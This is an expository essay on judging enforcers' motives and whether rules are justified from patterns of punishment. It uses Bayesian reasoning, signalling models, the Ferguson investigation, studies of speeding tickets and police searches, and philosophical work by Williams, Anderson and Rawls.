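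The vendor calculation allows for honest mistakes, since a disinterested inspector fines vendors with probability 0.1 under an unjustified ban. But an honest inspector who judges the ban only once will repeat any mistake with every vendor. Even if the learner could rule out greed, they should therefore give ten fines from this inspector a ratio of about 8, the same as for one fine.

It is also unclear what participants were rating. In Radkani and Saxe's version, they were asked how morally wrong the act is "in this society". Someone could answer by estimating what people in that society disapprove of, which concerns an enforced norm, or by judging whether the act really is wrong. Even on the second reading, whether an act is wrong is a different question from whether a rule against it is justified. Selling a clean sandwich without a licence may harm nobody, but a rule requiring licences may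 still be worth having because inspectors cannot check every sandwich.

The participants were all English-speaking adults in the United States, and they gave opinions about imaginary places. The model is very good at predicting what people like them will conclude, but those conclusions can be rational without being true. Bayes' rule specifies how an observer should revise beliefs about an authority, but not which beliefs to start with. An observer who starts with an unfounded prejudice against the inspector can therefore apply the rule correctly to every fine and keep the prejudice.

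Residents who disagree about the inspector may thus need evidence other than the number of his fines, such as where the money goes and whether his stated reasons match his choice of whom to fine. They will also have to treat his conduct with some caution, since people who punish consider how observers will judge them, as Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* (2022).

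## Testing the reasons enforcers give

Most enforcers give a reason when they punish someone. The food inspector says "hygiene" as he writes out a fine. If he would say this whatever his motive, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help residents who disagree about his motive settle the question.

A more specific reason can be better evidence of the inspector's motive. Suppose he says that a vendor's fridge is at 14°C, which anyone can check on the thermometer. To use invented figures, an inspector who cares about hygiene might be able to point to a fault like this in 80% of his fines, and one who wants revenue in only 20%, because he also fines stalls with nothing wrong. The remark would then be four times as likely to come with a fine from the first inspector as with a fine from the second.

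*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides economists' models of communication along similar lines. In one group, speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, so an inspector who avoids mentioning the temperature arouses suspicion. In the other, speakers can say whatever they like. Claims about one's own motives mostly belong in the second group, because nobody else can check them directly.

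### Crawford and Sobel's model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) contains the best-known model of the second kind. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

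For example, suppose a stall's dirtiness is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the inspector tells a magistrate how dirty it is. The magistrate wants a fine equal to the dirtiness, and the inspector wants a fine higher by *b*. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual fine and the fine they want.

If *b* is 0.1 and the magistrate believes exact figures, the inspector will add 0.1 to each of them. Once the magistrate starts subtracting 0.1, the inspector will add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports are therefore worthless, but a rough one can still be credible. The inspector can say "fairly clean" if the dirtiness is below 0.3 and "dirty" if it is above. The magistrate then sets the fine at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the dirtiness is exactly 0.3, the inspector wants a fine of 0.4, which is equally far from both. He prefers the lower fine for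 any cleaner stall and the higher fine for any dirtier one, so he has no reason to lie.

In this version of the model, a report can distinguish *N* ranges only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1:

| How much higher the inspector wants the fine (*b*) | Most ranges his reports can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With only one range, the magistrate learns nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel show that messages are, in one sense, more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

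The magistrate in this example knows exactly how far the inspector's wishes differ from his own, but residents have to guess. They face an even harder problem when they ask the inspector about his motives, because greedy and conscientious inspectors both want people to think they care about hygiene and so give the same answer.

### Statements against interest

An inspector's statement is stronger evidence when he has something to lose by making it. Suppose 5% of revenue-minded inspectors ever admit that their office needs the money, and 0.1% of hygiene-minded inspectors say the same, perhaps as a joke. An admission then multiplies the odds of a revenue motive by 50. If the inspector never makes one, those odds fall by only about 5%, because most revenue-minded inspectors never admit it either.

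Courts rely on similar reasoning. The US Federal Rules of Evidence let a court hear certain statements by an unavailable witness if they were so damaging to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them.

Whether a statement is against someone's interest depends on who is listening. An inspector who tells a journalist that he fines people for the money risks his job. If he says the same thing to a boss who has just asked inspectors to bring in more money, he may be hoping for a promotion and could be exaggerating.

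### Comparing the reason with the pattern

Residents can also ignore what the inspector says and look at whom he fines. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2004) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a second channel in which the sender loses something by misreporting. The model covers communication in general, but fines can be treated as such a channel. A greedy inspector who wants his fines to look like those of an inspector who cares about hygiene has to leave clean stalls alone and lose the income.

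An inspector's treatment of clean stalls is therefore the best evidence of motive. If an inspector motivated by hygiene fines a clean stall with probability 0.1, and one motivated by revenue does so with probability 0.9, one such fine multiplies the odds of revenue over hygiene by 9. A resident who thought the two motives equally likely would now put the probability of revenue at 90%. If the inspector doesn't fine the clean stall, the odds shift by the same factor towards hygiene. Fines on dirty stalls don't help distinguish the motives if both kinds of inspector would impose them.

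This test requires residents to recognise a clean stall without the inspector's help. If 30% of the stalls they think are clean are dirty, and either inspector fines a dirty stall with probability 0.9, a hygiene-minded inspector will fine 34% of their "clean" stalls. The ratio then falls from 9 to about 2.6.

Residents can make similar comparisons without inspecting any kitchens themselves:

| What to check | What fits a hygiene motive | What counts against it | A possible innocent explanation |
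|---|---|---|---|
| Does he punish like cases alike? | Equally dirty stalls get similar fines | Visiting vendors pay more than local ones | He had already warned the visitors |
| Whom does he exempt? | Sellers of low-risk food, such as whole fruit | Friends and officials | Another agency inspects them |
| Does he stop when the reason lapses? | Fines end once a vendor fixes the fault | Fines continue, or rise when the office is short of money | The by-law gives him no choice |

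### Ferguson, Missouri

The Department of Justice investigated law enforcement in Ferguson after a police officer killed Michael Brown there in August 2014. Its report, *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015), draws on interviews, thousands of emails and more than 35,000 pages of police records. It concludes that the city's need for revenue shaped enforcement more than public safety did.

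In the 2010 fiscal year, the city got $1.38 million of its $11.07 million in general revenue, or about 12%, from fines and fees. In its budget for 2015, it expected to get $3.09 million out of $13.26 million, or about 23%. Police and other officials issued roughly 90,000 citations and summonses between July 2010 and June 2014. They issued nearly 50% more in the last of those years than in the first, while charges for assault, drunk driving and stealing stayed about the same.

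The growth in tickets is weak evidence by itself, since a city might decide to take minor offences more seriously. Ferguson gave a reason of this kind in a 2011 report to the city council, in which the finance director explained that the prosecutor was recommending higher fines for common offences because so many people were not complying. But in the same report, the director presented the higher fines as one of several ways to collect more money, and noted with approval that Ferguson's fines were among the highest in the area. The fine for tall grass ranged from $77 to $102, compared with as little as $5 in another city.

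Enforcement did not closely match the reasons officials gave for it. A senior police commander told investigators that officers knew to charge people under municipal law instead of state law when a fine was likely, so that the city would get the money. Drivers charged with having a broken headlight could not get the charge dismissed by repairing the headlight until the investigators recommended a scheme that allowed it. City officials attributed the system's harsh effects on Black residents to a lack of "personal responsibility", while the judge, the court clerk and police supervisors helped themselves and their friends get out of tickets. The judge asked Ferguson's prosecutor, who also worked for a neighbouring city, to dismiss a red-light ticket he had received there, and she did.

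Officials were franker in their emails. In March 2010 the finance director warned the police chief that collections would be hard to raise unless officers wrote many more tickets. In 2014 he proposed extra traffic enforcement on a highway to "fill the revenue pipeline", and attached a calculation of the profit. The only drawbacks officials seem to have considered were the delay before tickets brought in money and a state limit on income from fines.

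These emails would damage the city in court, but they were not against their writers' interests at the time. A police chief who reported record collections to the city manager got congratulations, so he had a reason to sound keen. The emails are valuable because the writers were not trying to persuade the public of anything. They are especially good evidence of what the city's leaders wanted, because their subordinates were trying to supply it.

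The city objected that fines made up less than 12% of its revenue. The Department of Justice replied that this figure apparently included money reserved for particular purposes, and that the same fines would have been about 17% of the general fund. The investigators chose which emails to print, but the budgets and ticket counts came from the city's own records. They concluded that racial bias also shaped enforcement, so revenue was not the only improper motive. A learner who considers only hygiene and revenue can similarly overlook a third motive.

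Ferguson has been under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform, since 2016 (Davis, 2026, *Ferguson lays out road map to ending consent decree*). In October 2026 the city published a plan for ending federal oversight, but *Ferguson plans for end of federal police oversight* (Brown, 2026) reports that the city had not yet shown that it met the requirements.

The Department of Justice found that police in Lexington, Mississippi, made arrests for minor offences to raise money. A later settlement, which Bates (2026) describes in *DOJ reaches settlement with Mississippi police department*, bars the city from setting quotas or incentives for stops, citations, arrests or related revenue. If the settlement works, a ticket in Lexington will be better evidence that the driver did something wrong.

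### Speeding fines and town budgets

Ferguson's officials were unusually candid in writing, but economists have looked for the same motive in places where nobody wrote it down. In *Political Economy at Any Speed*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2007) studied speeding stops in Massachusetts, outside Boston, in April and May 2001. Officers could choose between a fine and a warning that had no consequences, and towns kept half of the money from speeding fines.

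Officers fined local drivers in 30% of stops and out-of-town drivers in 51%. Differences in driving could explain some of this gap. After allowing for speed, age, sex, race and the town's finances, Makowsky and Stratmann still found that local officers were about 10 percentage points more likely to fine a driver from elsewhere in the state than a resident, and about 20 points more likely to fine a driver from another state.

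Fining drivers who live far away more often doesn't fit a pure safety motive, but it doesn't prove a revenue motive either. An officer may have to attend court if a driver appeals, and people who live far away are less likely to appeal, so an officer who only wanted to avoid work would also fine them more often. State troopers, who don't work for the town, were also harder on drivers who lived far from the court. Local officers might also go easy on people they know, but Makowsky and Stratmann found the same preference for residents in municipalities of more than 50,000 people, where officers are less likely to know the driver.

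The towns' budgets offer a sharper test. Massachusetts limits how much a town can raise from property tax unless its voters approve more. In towns where voters had refused an increase, the probability of a fine was about 28 percentage points higher, mainly for out-of-town drivers. State troopers in the same places reacted much less, although the statistical evidence for this difference was only moderate. Refusing a tax increase doesn't make speeding more dangerous, and if it did, the troopers should have responded too.

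*Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner 2009) found that police in North Carolina wrote more tickets in the year after local revenue fell. When revenue recovered, the number of tickets did not drop significantly. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the revenue explanation, which predicts that the extra tickets will stop once the town no longer needs the money. Perhaps local governments get used to the income.

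### Enforcers who expect an audience

These tests work best on enforcers who don't know about them. In the 2022 model by Radkani and colleagues, a punisher considers the direct consequences of punishing and also what observers will conclude. The value of an action *a* is:

U(a) = U_base(a) + α_reputation × P(desired impression | a)

U_base covers the consequences for the punisher, the target and society. The last term is the probability that observers will form the impression the punisher wants, multiplied by how much the punisher cares about making that impression. The punisher estimates this probability by imagining observers inferring motives from the action, much as participants did in the experiments with invented societies.

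People who want to look unselfish can become more likely to punish when it costs them something and less likely when it pays, the reverse of the usual pattern. Radkani and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less willing to punish an unfair player if they would receive a small payment for it. In another study, people imagined being able to punish a colleague for insider trading. A small reward made them less willing, but a very large one restored their willingness. Other experiments found that people punished more when a future partner was watching. Radkani and colleagues chose their model's settings to reproduce these patterns and did not search for the best fit, so the match illustrates the model more than it tests it.

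Suppose an inspector who is after revenue fines clean stalls with probability 0.2 when he believes residents are watching, instead of 0.9. If an inspector who cares about hygiene spares a clean stall with probability 0.9, each one spared under observation should multiply the odds in favour of hygiene by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. After ten clean stalls without a fine, the combined ratio is about 3.2. A resident who didn't realise that the inspector was performing would multiply the odds by 9 each time and become almost certain that he was honest.

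Makowsky and Stratmann suspected something similar in their own results. They found that officers were more likely to fine Hispanic drivers, but no discrimination against Black drivers. They suggest that officers may have known the state was collecting data on race and taken special care. Enforcers can less easily prepare for unannounced checks, or for the use of records from before anyone planned an investigation.

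The observers in Radkani and colleagues' model are somewhat naive because they assume that the punisher does not care what they think. Real observers can suspect that a punishment is partly for show, and a clever enforcer can anticipate that suspicion. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* extends the framework to authorities facing a polarized public, and distinguishes those who want to shape moral beliefs from those who want to protect their own reputation. These aims can conflict. A harsh sentence might convince half the public that an act is wrong and the other half that the judge is cruel, so its severity may depend on whose opinion the judge cares about.

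### Insincere reasons, bad reasons and unjustified rules

If the residents show that hygiene is not why the inspector fines people, they have shown that the reason he gives is insincere. Hygiene may still be a good reason for the rule, because dirty food makes people ill whatever his motives.

A sincere reason can also be a bad one. The Fijian women who said that eating shark would give a baby rough skin presumably believed it, but avoiding shark still protected them from poison. Refuting the reason someone gives for a rule removes only one argument for it. To prove the rule unjustified, a critic has to show that the other reasons for it are also insufficient, including reasons nobody has mentioned.

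The Massachusetts speeding fines show how much these conclusions can differ. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents*, Makowsky and Stratmann (2008) asked whether the tickets that towns wrote when they were short of money made the roads safer. The effect of tickets is normally hard to measure because police write more of them where driving is dangerous, so tickets and crashes rise together. Budget troubles help avoid this problem because they lead to extra tickets for reasons unrelated to how people drive.

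Makowsky and Stratmann estimated from data on more than 300 towns over 21 months that 100 additional tickets prevented about 14 crashes and six injuries. A comparison that adjusted only for lasting differences between towns and for monthly changes linked 100 additional tickets to about five or six fewer crashes. The effect on deaths was less clear. They assumed that a town's budget troubles affect crashes only through tickets. A poor town might also neglect its roads, but they adjusted for maintenance spending, and any neglect they missed would have made tickets look less effective.

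A town that said it wrote these extra tickets for safety would have been insincere, yet safety was a good reason to write them. A learner who discovers the budget motive should therefore stop treating the number of tickets as a sign of how dangerous the drivers were, but should not conclude that the speed limit is a bad rule. The crash figures separately support enforcing it. They do not settle whether the towns enforced it fairly, because many of the extra tickets went to drivers from elsewhere, who had no vote on the taxes that their fines helped to replace.

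## Who bears the costs of a rule

A learner can often find out who bears the costs of a rule more easily than what its enforcer wants. Under the food-licence rule, the inspector spends time and makes enemies, and the vendors he fines lose money. Other vendors pay for licences, and some good cooks never open a stall because they can't afford a licence. The time the inspector spends and the enemies he makes are evidence of his motives, and the fines can show whether he treats vendors alike. The licence fees, and the exclusion of cooks who can't pay them, can be reasons against the rule itself.

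### What an enforcer gives up

An inspector who loses money whenever he fines someone is not doing it for the money, but he may make up the loss in other ways. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that people who punish selfishness towards strangers can earn a reputation that later benefits them.

In the model, a Signaller decides whether to punish a selfish act, and a Chooser sees that decision and decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. Some Signallers are trustworthy and others would exploit a partner, but the Chooser cannot tell which are which. Punishing costs a Signaller either less or more than a partnership is worth. The main assumption is that trustworthy Signallers more often face the lower cost. One reason is that whatever rewards them for treating others well, such as returned favours, also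 tends to reward them for protecting others. They also attract more partners, who can shield them from retaliation.

The strength of this signal is a likelihood ratio. Suppose 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative people face the low cost of punishing, and only they punish. Trustworthy people are then four times as likely to punish as exploitative people, so the ratio is 4. Let *b* be the probability that a random Signaller is trustworthy multiplied by what the Chooser would gain from such a partner, and *c* the probability that the Signaller is exploitative multiplied by what the Chooser would lose. The Chooser gains on average from accepting a punisher if the ratio is greater than *c*/*b*. In simulations with a ratio of 4 and *c* twice as large as *b*, punishing evolved as a signal when no other was available. It became rarer as Jordan and colleagues made a second signal, helping,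 more informative.

They then tested the idea online. A Signaller could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. In another version, the Signaller also had a separate chance to share money. A Chooser who knew what the Signaller had done then decided how much money to entrust to them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the Signaller decided how much to return.

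| | Signaller could only punish (397 pairs) | Signaller could punish and help (393 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% |
| Extra trust in punishers | 16 percentage points | 4 percentage points |
| Extra money that punishers returned | 8 percentage points | No significant difference |

Punishing was therefore a reliable sign of good character only when no better sign, such as helping, was available. Even when punishing was also possible, helpers received 37 percentage points more than non-helpers and returned 22 points more. If an inspector writes fines even though doing so leaves him somewhat worse off, but won't spend ten minutes showing a vendor how to fix her fridge, his fines are weak evidence of good character.

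Choosers might have trusted punishers only because they feared them. To test this, the researchers replaced the trust game with one in which choosers could gain by being generous to people who retaliate. In that game, punishers received only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers.

None of this shows that the rule behind a punishment is good. Participants presumably already approved of sharing, so a punisher could gain their trust by defending it. Where people condemn something harmless, someone who wants a good reputation has the same reason to punish it at a personal loss. Willingness to punish at a loss is therefore good evidence that the audience condemns an act, but weaker evidence that the act deserves condemnation.

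The strength of a sanction as evidence that a rule is justified depends partly on whether the punisher had an audience. Suppose half of a town's residents are conscientious, and report an unlicensed vendor with probability 0.6 if the licence rule is justified and 0.1 if it isn't. The other half want to impress their neighbours, and report her with probability 0.5 either way, but only if the neighbours will hear about it. A public report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.30, or about 1.8. An anonymous report has a ratio of 6, because only conscientious residents make one. This example probably overstates the difference. Jordan and colleagues suggest that punishers often act from outrage without calculating, so habits formed in public can carry over to situations where nobody is watching.

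### Unequal enforcement and the outcome test

A group may draw more penalties because its members break the rule more often, or because enforcers are quicker to suspect them. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often enforcers' suspicions about each group are correct. If police searches of black drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching black drivers on weaker grounds. This *outcome test* is now among the most popular ways to detect discrimination, according to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024).

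The outcome test can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. In an invented example, an inspector chooses which stalls to check and can judge from the street how likely each is to be dirty. There are 40 local stalls and 40 visiting ones. In each group, 20 stalls have a 20% chance of being dirty. The other 20 have a 40% chance if they are local and an 80% chance if visiting. The inspector checks every visiting stall but only the riskier local ones.

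| | Stalls he checks | Dirty kitchens he finds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Visiting | 40 | 4 + 16 = 20 | 50% |

The inspector is biased against visitors, because he checks a visiting stall with a 20% risk and leaves a local stall with the same risk alone. But his checks of local stalls succeed less often, so the outcome test suggests that he is biased against locals. His bias shows only in these borderline cases, while the success rate averages over every stall he checks, including the very dirty visiting ones. Statisticians call this problem *infra-marginality*.

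Differences in search success rates can make a fair enforcer look biased. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, imagine officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If the white drivers they search all have a 75% chance and the black drivers a 50% chance, searches of black drivers will find contraband less often, even though the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

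### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' alternative, the *threshold test*, estimates how suspicious officers must be before they search. In their model, an officer who stops a driver estimates the probability that the driver is carrying contraband. The officer searches if this estimate reaches a threshold, which may differ by the driver's race and the police department. The probability that the officer then finds contraband equals the officer's estimate.

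For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns: the average risk among stopped drivers, how much the risk varies between them, and the threshold. The records provide only two figures, the search rate and the success rate, and many combinations of the unknowns would fit them. The researchers therefore assume that the average and the variation each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this cuts the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. Without this assumption, the data could not distinguish a lower threshold from a different mix of drivers.

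They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014:

| Driver's race | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated search threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

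The outcome test suggests discrimination against Asian drivers, but the threshold test shows little or none. In Raleigh, searches found contraband on 16% of black drivers and 13% of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against black drivers, because it estimates that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was at least 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. The results probably differ because officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped black drivers. That would raise the success rate for searches of black drivers even if officers also searched others on little evidence.

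The main result held when the researchers counted only searches that require the stricter legal standard of probable cause, and when they analysed years, times of day and age groups separately. When they replaced race with the day of the week, they found almost no difference in thresholds, as expected. But the records don't show what officers expected to find. If officers have a lower threshold for searching for cocaine than for marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often in some groups, the groups' thresholds could differ without any bias. Police in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods might also search more readily, whatever the driver's race. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also points out a practical drawback: the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out.

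### What unequal thresholds show about the rule

Unequal thresholds should change what a learner concludes from the number of penalties. The North Carolina figures imply that police found contraband in about 1.6% of stops of black drivers and 1.0% of stops of white drivers. Some of that gap may exist only because officers searched black drivers more readily. This also burdened drivers who were carrying nothing. About 38 of every 1,000 black drivers whom police stopped went through a search that found nothing, compared with about 21 of every 1,000 white drivers.

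However, unequal thresholds are not evidence that the ban on contraband is unjustified. A search counts as a success if it finds what the law forbids, so these tests, like Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores, don't measure whether the rules are justified. Police could correct the inequality by using one threshold for everyone, without changing the law.

Who bears a rule's costs still matters indirectly, because the rule's survival is weaker evidence that it is justified when enforcers spare the people who could repeal it. If councillors' friends never get fined for tall grass, the council may not notice that the fine is absurd.

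### Silence and acceptance

Records of sanctions leave out most of the people who comply with a rule. A cook who doesn't sell food because she can't afford a licence never meets the inspector, so a learner who counts fines won't notice her. She and others who comply may not accept the rule, even if they don't complain.

The riskier it is for vendors to complain about a rule, the less their silence shows that its burdens are acceptable to them. Suppose complaining is safe, and 90% of vendors keep quiet if the burdens are acceptable, compared with 30% if they aren't. One vendor's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of acceptability. If the inspector can take away a complainer's licence, the shares who keep quiet might be 99% and 90%. Silence then has a ratio of only 1.1, while a complaint is ten times as likely if the burdens are unacceptable, so one complaint outweighs the silence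 of many vendors.

Power can also change what people sincerely believe. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) argues that a state owes a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority, and that its power alone cannot supply one. Since coercion can train people to accept coercion, Williams adds the *critical theory principle*, which says that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if they accept it only because of the power it is supposed to justify. He thinks racial and sexual hierarchies are easy cases, because the people on top have an obvious motive to believe in them and the people underneath have grown up under their control.

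Power of this kind is an undercutting defeater. If a town's schools would have taught vendors to approve of licences whether or not the rule was justified, the vendors' approval has a ratio of 1. Williams admits that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief in the relevant sense. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) quotes a narrower version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness*, about people who discover that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept a moral claim. Most beliefs have several causes, so a learner usually has reason to discount acceptance without excluding it.

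In *Against Realist Ideology Critique*, Sleat (2023) objects to a theory that developed from this principle. If a dominant group has spread a belief that serves its interests, we have grounds for suspicion, but the belief isn't necessarily biased, and people may still be justified in holding it. For example, a government may teach children that bribery is wrong partly to protect itself, and the children will still be right to believe it.

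Rossi (2024) defends such a theory in *Critical Responsiveness* and offers part of a reply. His example is the belief that "father knows best", which is unreliable if children learn it in a family that the father controls. People who judge their own case are sometimes right, but we should not expect them to be as accurate as other judges. Suspicion is enough for a learner, which has to decide how much weight to give people's acceptance and does not have to reject the rule on these grounds. The learner can look for acceptance that the enforcer had less chance to shape, for example among vendors who grew up in another town or have since moved away.

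Aytac objects that the principle condemns too much. A state's treatment of outsiders can shape its citizens' sense of who they are, and some may accept its authority for that reason even though the state isn't dominating them. This is a serious problem for a theory that uses the principle to detect domination. It matters less to a learner, because these citizens' approval is weak evidence anyway.

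### Slavery and the evidence of resistance

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that powerful people need outside help to correct their moral beliefs. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an episode of the podcast Examining Ethics, she argues that people who can impose rules on others tend to favour themselves, often in good faith. Many American slaveholders sincerely claimed that enslaved people were content, and better off than wage workers in the North.

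One of her examples of this bias is Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem. He held that women should have equal rights immediately because the existing laws violated their rights. He also held that the laws violated enslaved people's rights, but he proposed freeing them over several decades, partly to spare their owners sudden ruin. Although he reasoned carefully, he applied a different standard to people further from his own circle.

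According to Anderson, enslaved people's resistance provided evidence missing from such reasoning. They kept escaping north, but free workers did not go south and ask for masters. Enslaved people who did not escape left plantations without a pass, broke tools, or killed and roasted their owners' pigs. She interprets each act as a declaration that the person did not accept the regime. An observer who recorded only the punishments would have learned that owners enforced slavery's rules. The acts themselves showed how heavy the burden was, since people took terrible risks to escape it.

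Anderson also thinks evidence alone is not enough, because people in power can ignore criticism that doesn't affect them. Protest has to disrupt their lives before they will reconsider. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, extends the argument to Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after abolition. Freed people disputed the terms of their work, and in each case won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. Their participation also partly corrected racist beliefs about them.

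Critics can object that this gives protest too much weight. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the history of abolition, describes antislavery feeling as already widespread by the 1780s. Almost every moral tradition had called slavery "against nature", but people found ways to justify it. Perhaps most people already knew enough to see that slavery was wrong, and protest mainly made it harder to do nothing. Laws also protect animals and young children, who never organised a movement. People with bad causes protest too, and slaveholders went to war to keep slavery despite enormous losses to themselves.

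The first two points count against the view that only protest changes moral beliefs, but they don't reduce protest's value as evidence. The one-way movement of people north would have refuted the claim that enslaved people were content even if nobody had changed their mind. The slaveholders' war is a harder case because it shows that protesters' sacrifices are evidence of how much they want something, and not necessarily of whether they have a right to it. Haslanger (2020) similarly warns in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* that some practices seem to raise people's consciousness of injustice without giving them good grounds for their new beliefs. A learner therefore has to ask what the protesters would lose if the rule stayed. Enslaved people would remain the property of slaveholders, who wanted to keep owning them.

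### The two roles of a burden

Suppose the licence rule places a heavy burden on visiting vendors, who cannot vote in the town. This makes fines weaker evidence that the rule is justified, because voters who don't bear the burden may keep the rule even if it does little good. The burden is also a direct reason against the rule, since the vendors lose part of their income. Both points are sound, but a learner can easily count one of them twice.

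Bayes' rule keeps them apart if the learner takes the burden into account first and then asks what enforcement adds. None of the writers above proposes this calculation, but it follows from the odds form of the rule:

odds that the rule is justified, given the burden and enforcement = odds given the burden alone × P(enforcement | justified, burden) / P(enforcement | not justified, burden)

The burden a rule imposes is a reason against it, so it affects the prior odds that the rule is justified. The burden can also affect how strongly enforcement supports the rule, and this effect belongs in the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, considering the burden lowers the prior odds from even to 1 to 2. Where the burdened people can vote, towns enforce 60% of justified rules of this kind and 20% of unjustified ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Where they can't vote, towns enforce 60% of justified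 rules and 50% of unjustified ones, a ratio of 1.2.

| What the learner takes into account | Odds before enforcement | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the rule is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither role | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Only the weaker evidence | 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Only the direct reason | 1/2 | 3 | 60% |
| Both, once each | 1/2 | 1.2 | 38% |
| The direct reason twice | 1/2 | 0.6 | 23% |

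In the last row, the learner mistakenly counts the same unfairness twice. The odds of 1 to 2 already include the unfairness of fining people with no vote, but the learner also treats each fine as a sign that the rule is bad, which halves the ratio from 1.2 to 0.6. Apart from that unfairness, the learner has no reason to set the ratio below 1, because towns in this example still enforce justified rules slightly more often than unjustified ones.

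Protest can lead to the same mistake. If the learner found out how heavy the burden was only because the vendors went on strike, the odds of 1 to 2 already account for the strike. The learner should lower them again only if the strike revealed something else, such as a promise the town had broken.

The two roles can also occur separately. A rule that makes visiting vendors park on the far side of the square burdens them only slightly, so they have little reason to object. The town's enforcement is still weak evidence that the rule is justified, because no voter has to walk the extra distance. If councillors close their own restaurants under a strict hygiene rule, the burden is a real reason against the rule, and contractualist tests address how strong such a reason must be to reject it. But the councillors' willingness to bear that burden makes their enforcement better evidence that the rule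 is justified.

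## Reflective equilibrium with enforced rules as starting points

A learner who lowers the odds that a burdensome rule is justified to 1 to 2 before counting any fines is relying on a moral view about how much such burdens matter. Fines cannot supply that view, as Hume's objection showed. Moral philosophers most often look for such a view through *reflective equilibrium*, in which a person starts with moral judgments she holds, looks for principles that would account for them, and revises both until they agree.

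Someone who grew up in the inspector's town probably holds many of her judgments because the town enforces them. Reflective equilibrium lets her start from those judgments. She asks whether her belief that a rule is justified fits her other beliefs, rather than how likely a fine would be if the rule were unjustified.

Nelson Goodman proposed the method for logic in 1955, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. He held that we test rules of inference against the particular inferences we accept, and correct some of those inferences in light of the rules. John Rawls gave the method its name and made it prominent in ethics.

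### Which judgments may enter

Rawls (1951) began *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* with the judgments of competent people. A competent judge has at least ordinary intelligence, knows the facts, keeps an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were her own. Rawls did not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because he wanted to use competent judgments to test principles. He also refused to define it by race or class, because he considered doing so the mark of an ideology.

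Even a competent person's judgment counts only if it meets seven conditions. The right-hand column applies them to the vendor case:

| Rawls's condition | What it would exclude |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding either way | The view of a licensed vendor who could lose her licence for criticising the ban |
| The judge does not stand to gain personally | The view of an inspector on commission, or of a shopkeeper who wants less competition |
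| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Opinions about imaginary markets |
| The judge has studied the facts and everyone concerned has had a hearing | A fine written on the spot |
| The judge feels certain | A resident's guess |
| Competent judges at other times and places agree | A verdict that competent people in other towns reject |
| The judge did not consciously derive the verdict from ethical principles | A verdict deduced from a theory of free trade |

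The last condition prevents circular reasoning, since a principle would pass any test that consisted of judgments derived from it. Philosophers who use the method today have dropped the ban on imaginary cases and rely heavily on invented examples, such as runaway trolleys.

Most fines fail several of these conditions. An honest inspector who follows the by-law may never have judged whether it is good. The conditions on fear and gain also exclude many vendors, who would profit if the town repealed the ban. A judge still has to hear the vendors' side before her own judgment can count.

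The next step in Rawls's procedure is to find principles that would lead any competent person to the same verdicts, case by case. A principle gains further support if competent people accept it after open discussion and it settles cases that used to puzzle them. A principle can also overturn some of the judgments the procedure started from. When that happens, Rawls thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain the mistaken judgments as the result of factual error or bias.

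Rawls also tested the Inquisition's reason for prosecuting heretics, which was that they increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's interest in salvation. He replied that no evidence acceptable in ordinary inductive reasoning supported this belief. His principles allow one person's claim to give way only when there is good evidence that it would interfere with someone else's, so he concluded that the Inquisition's proceedings were unjust.

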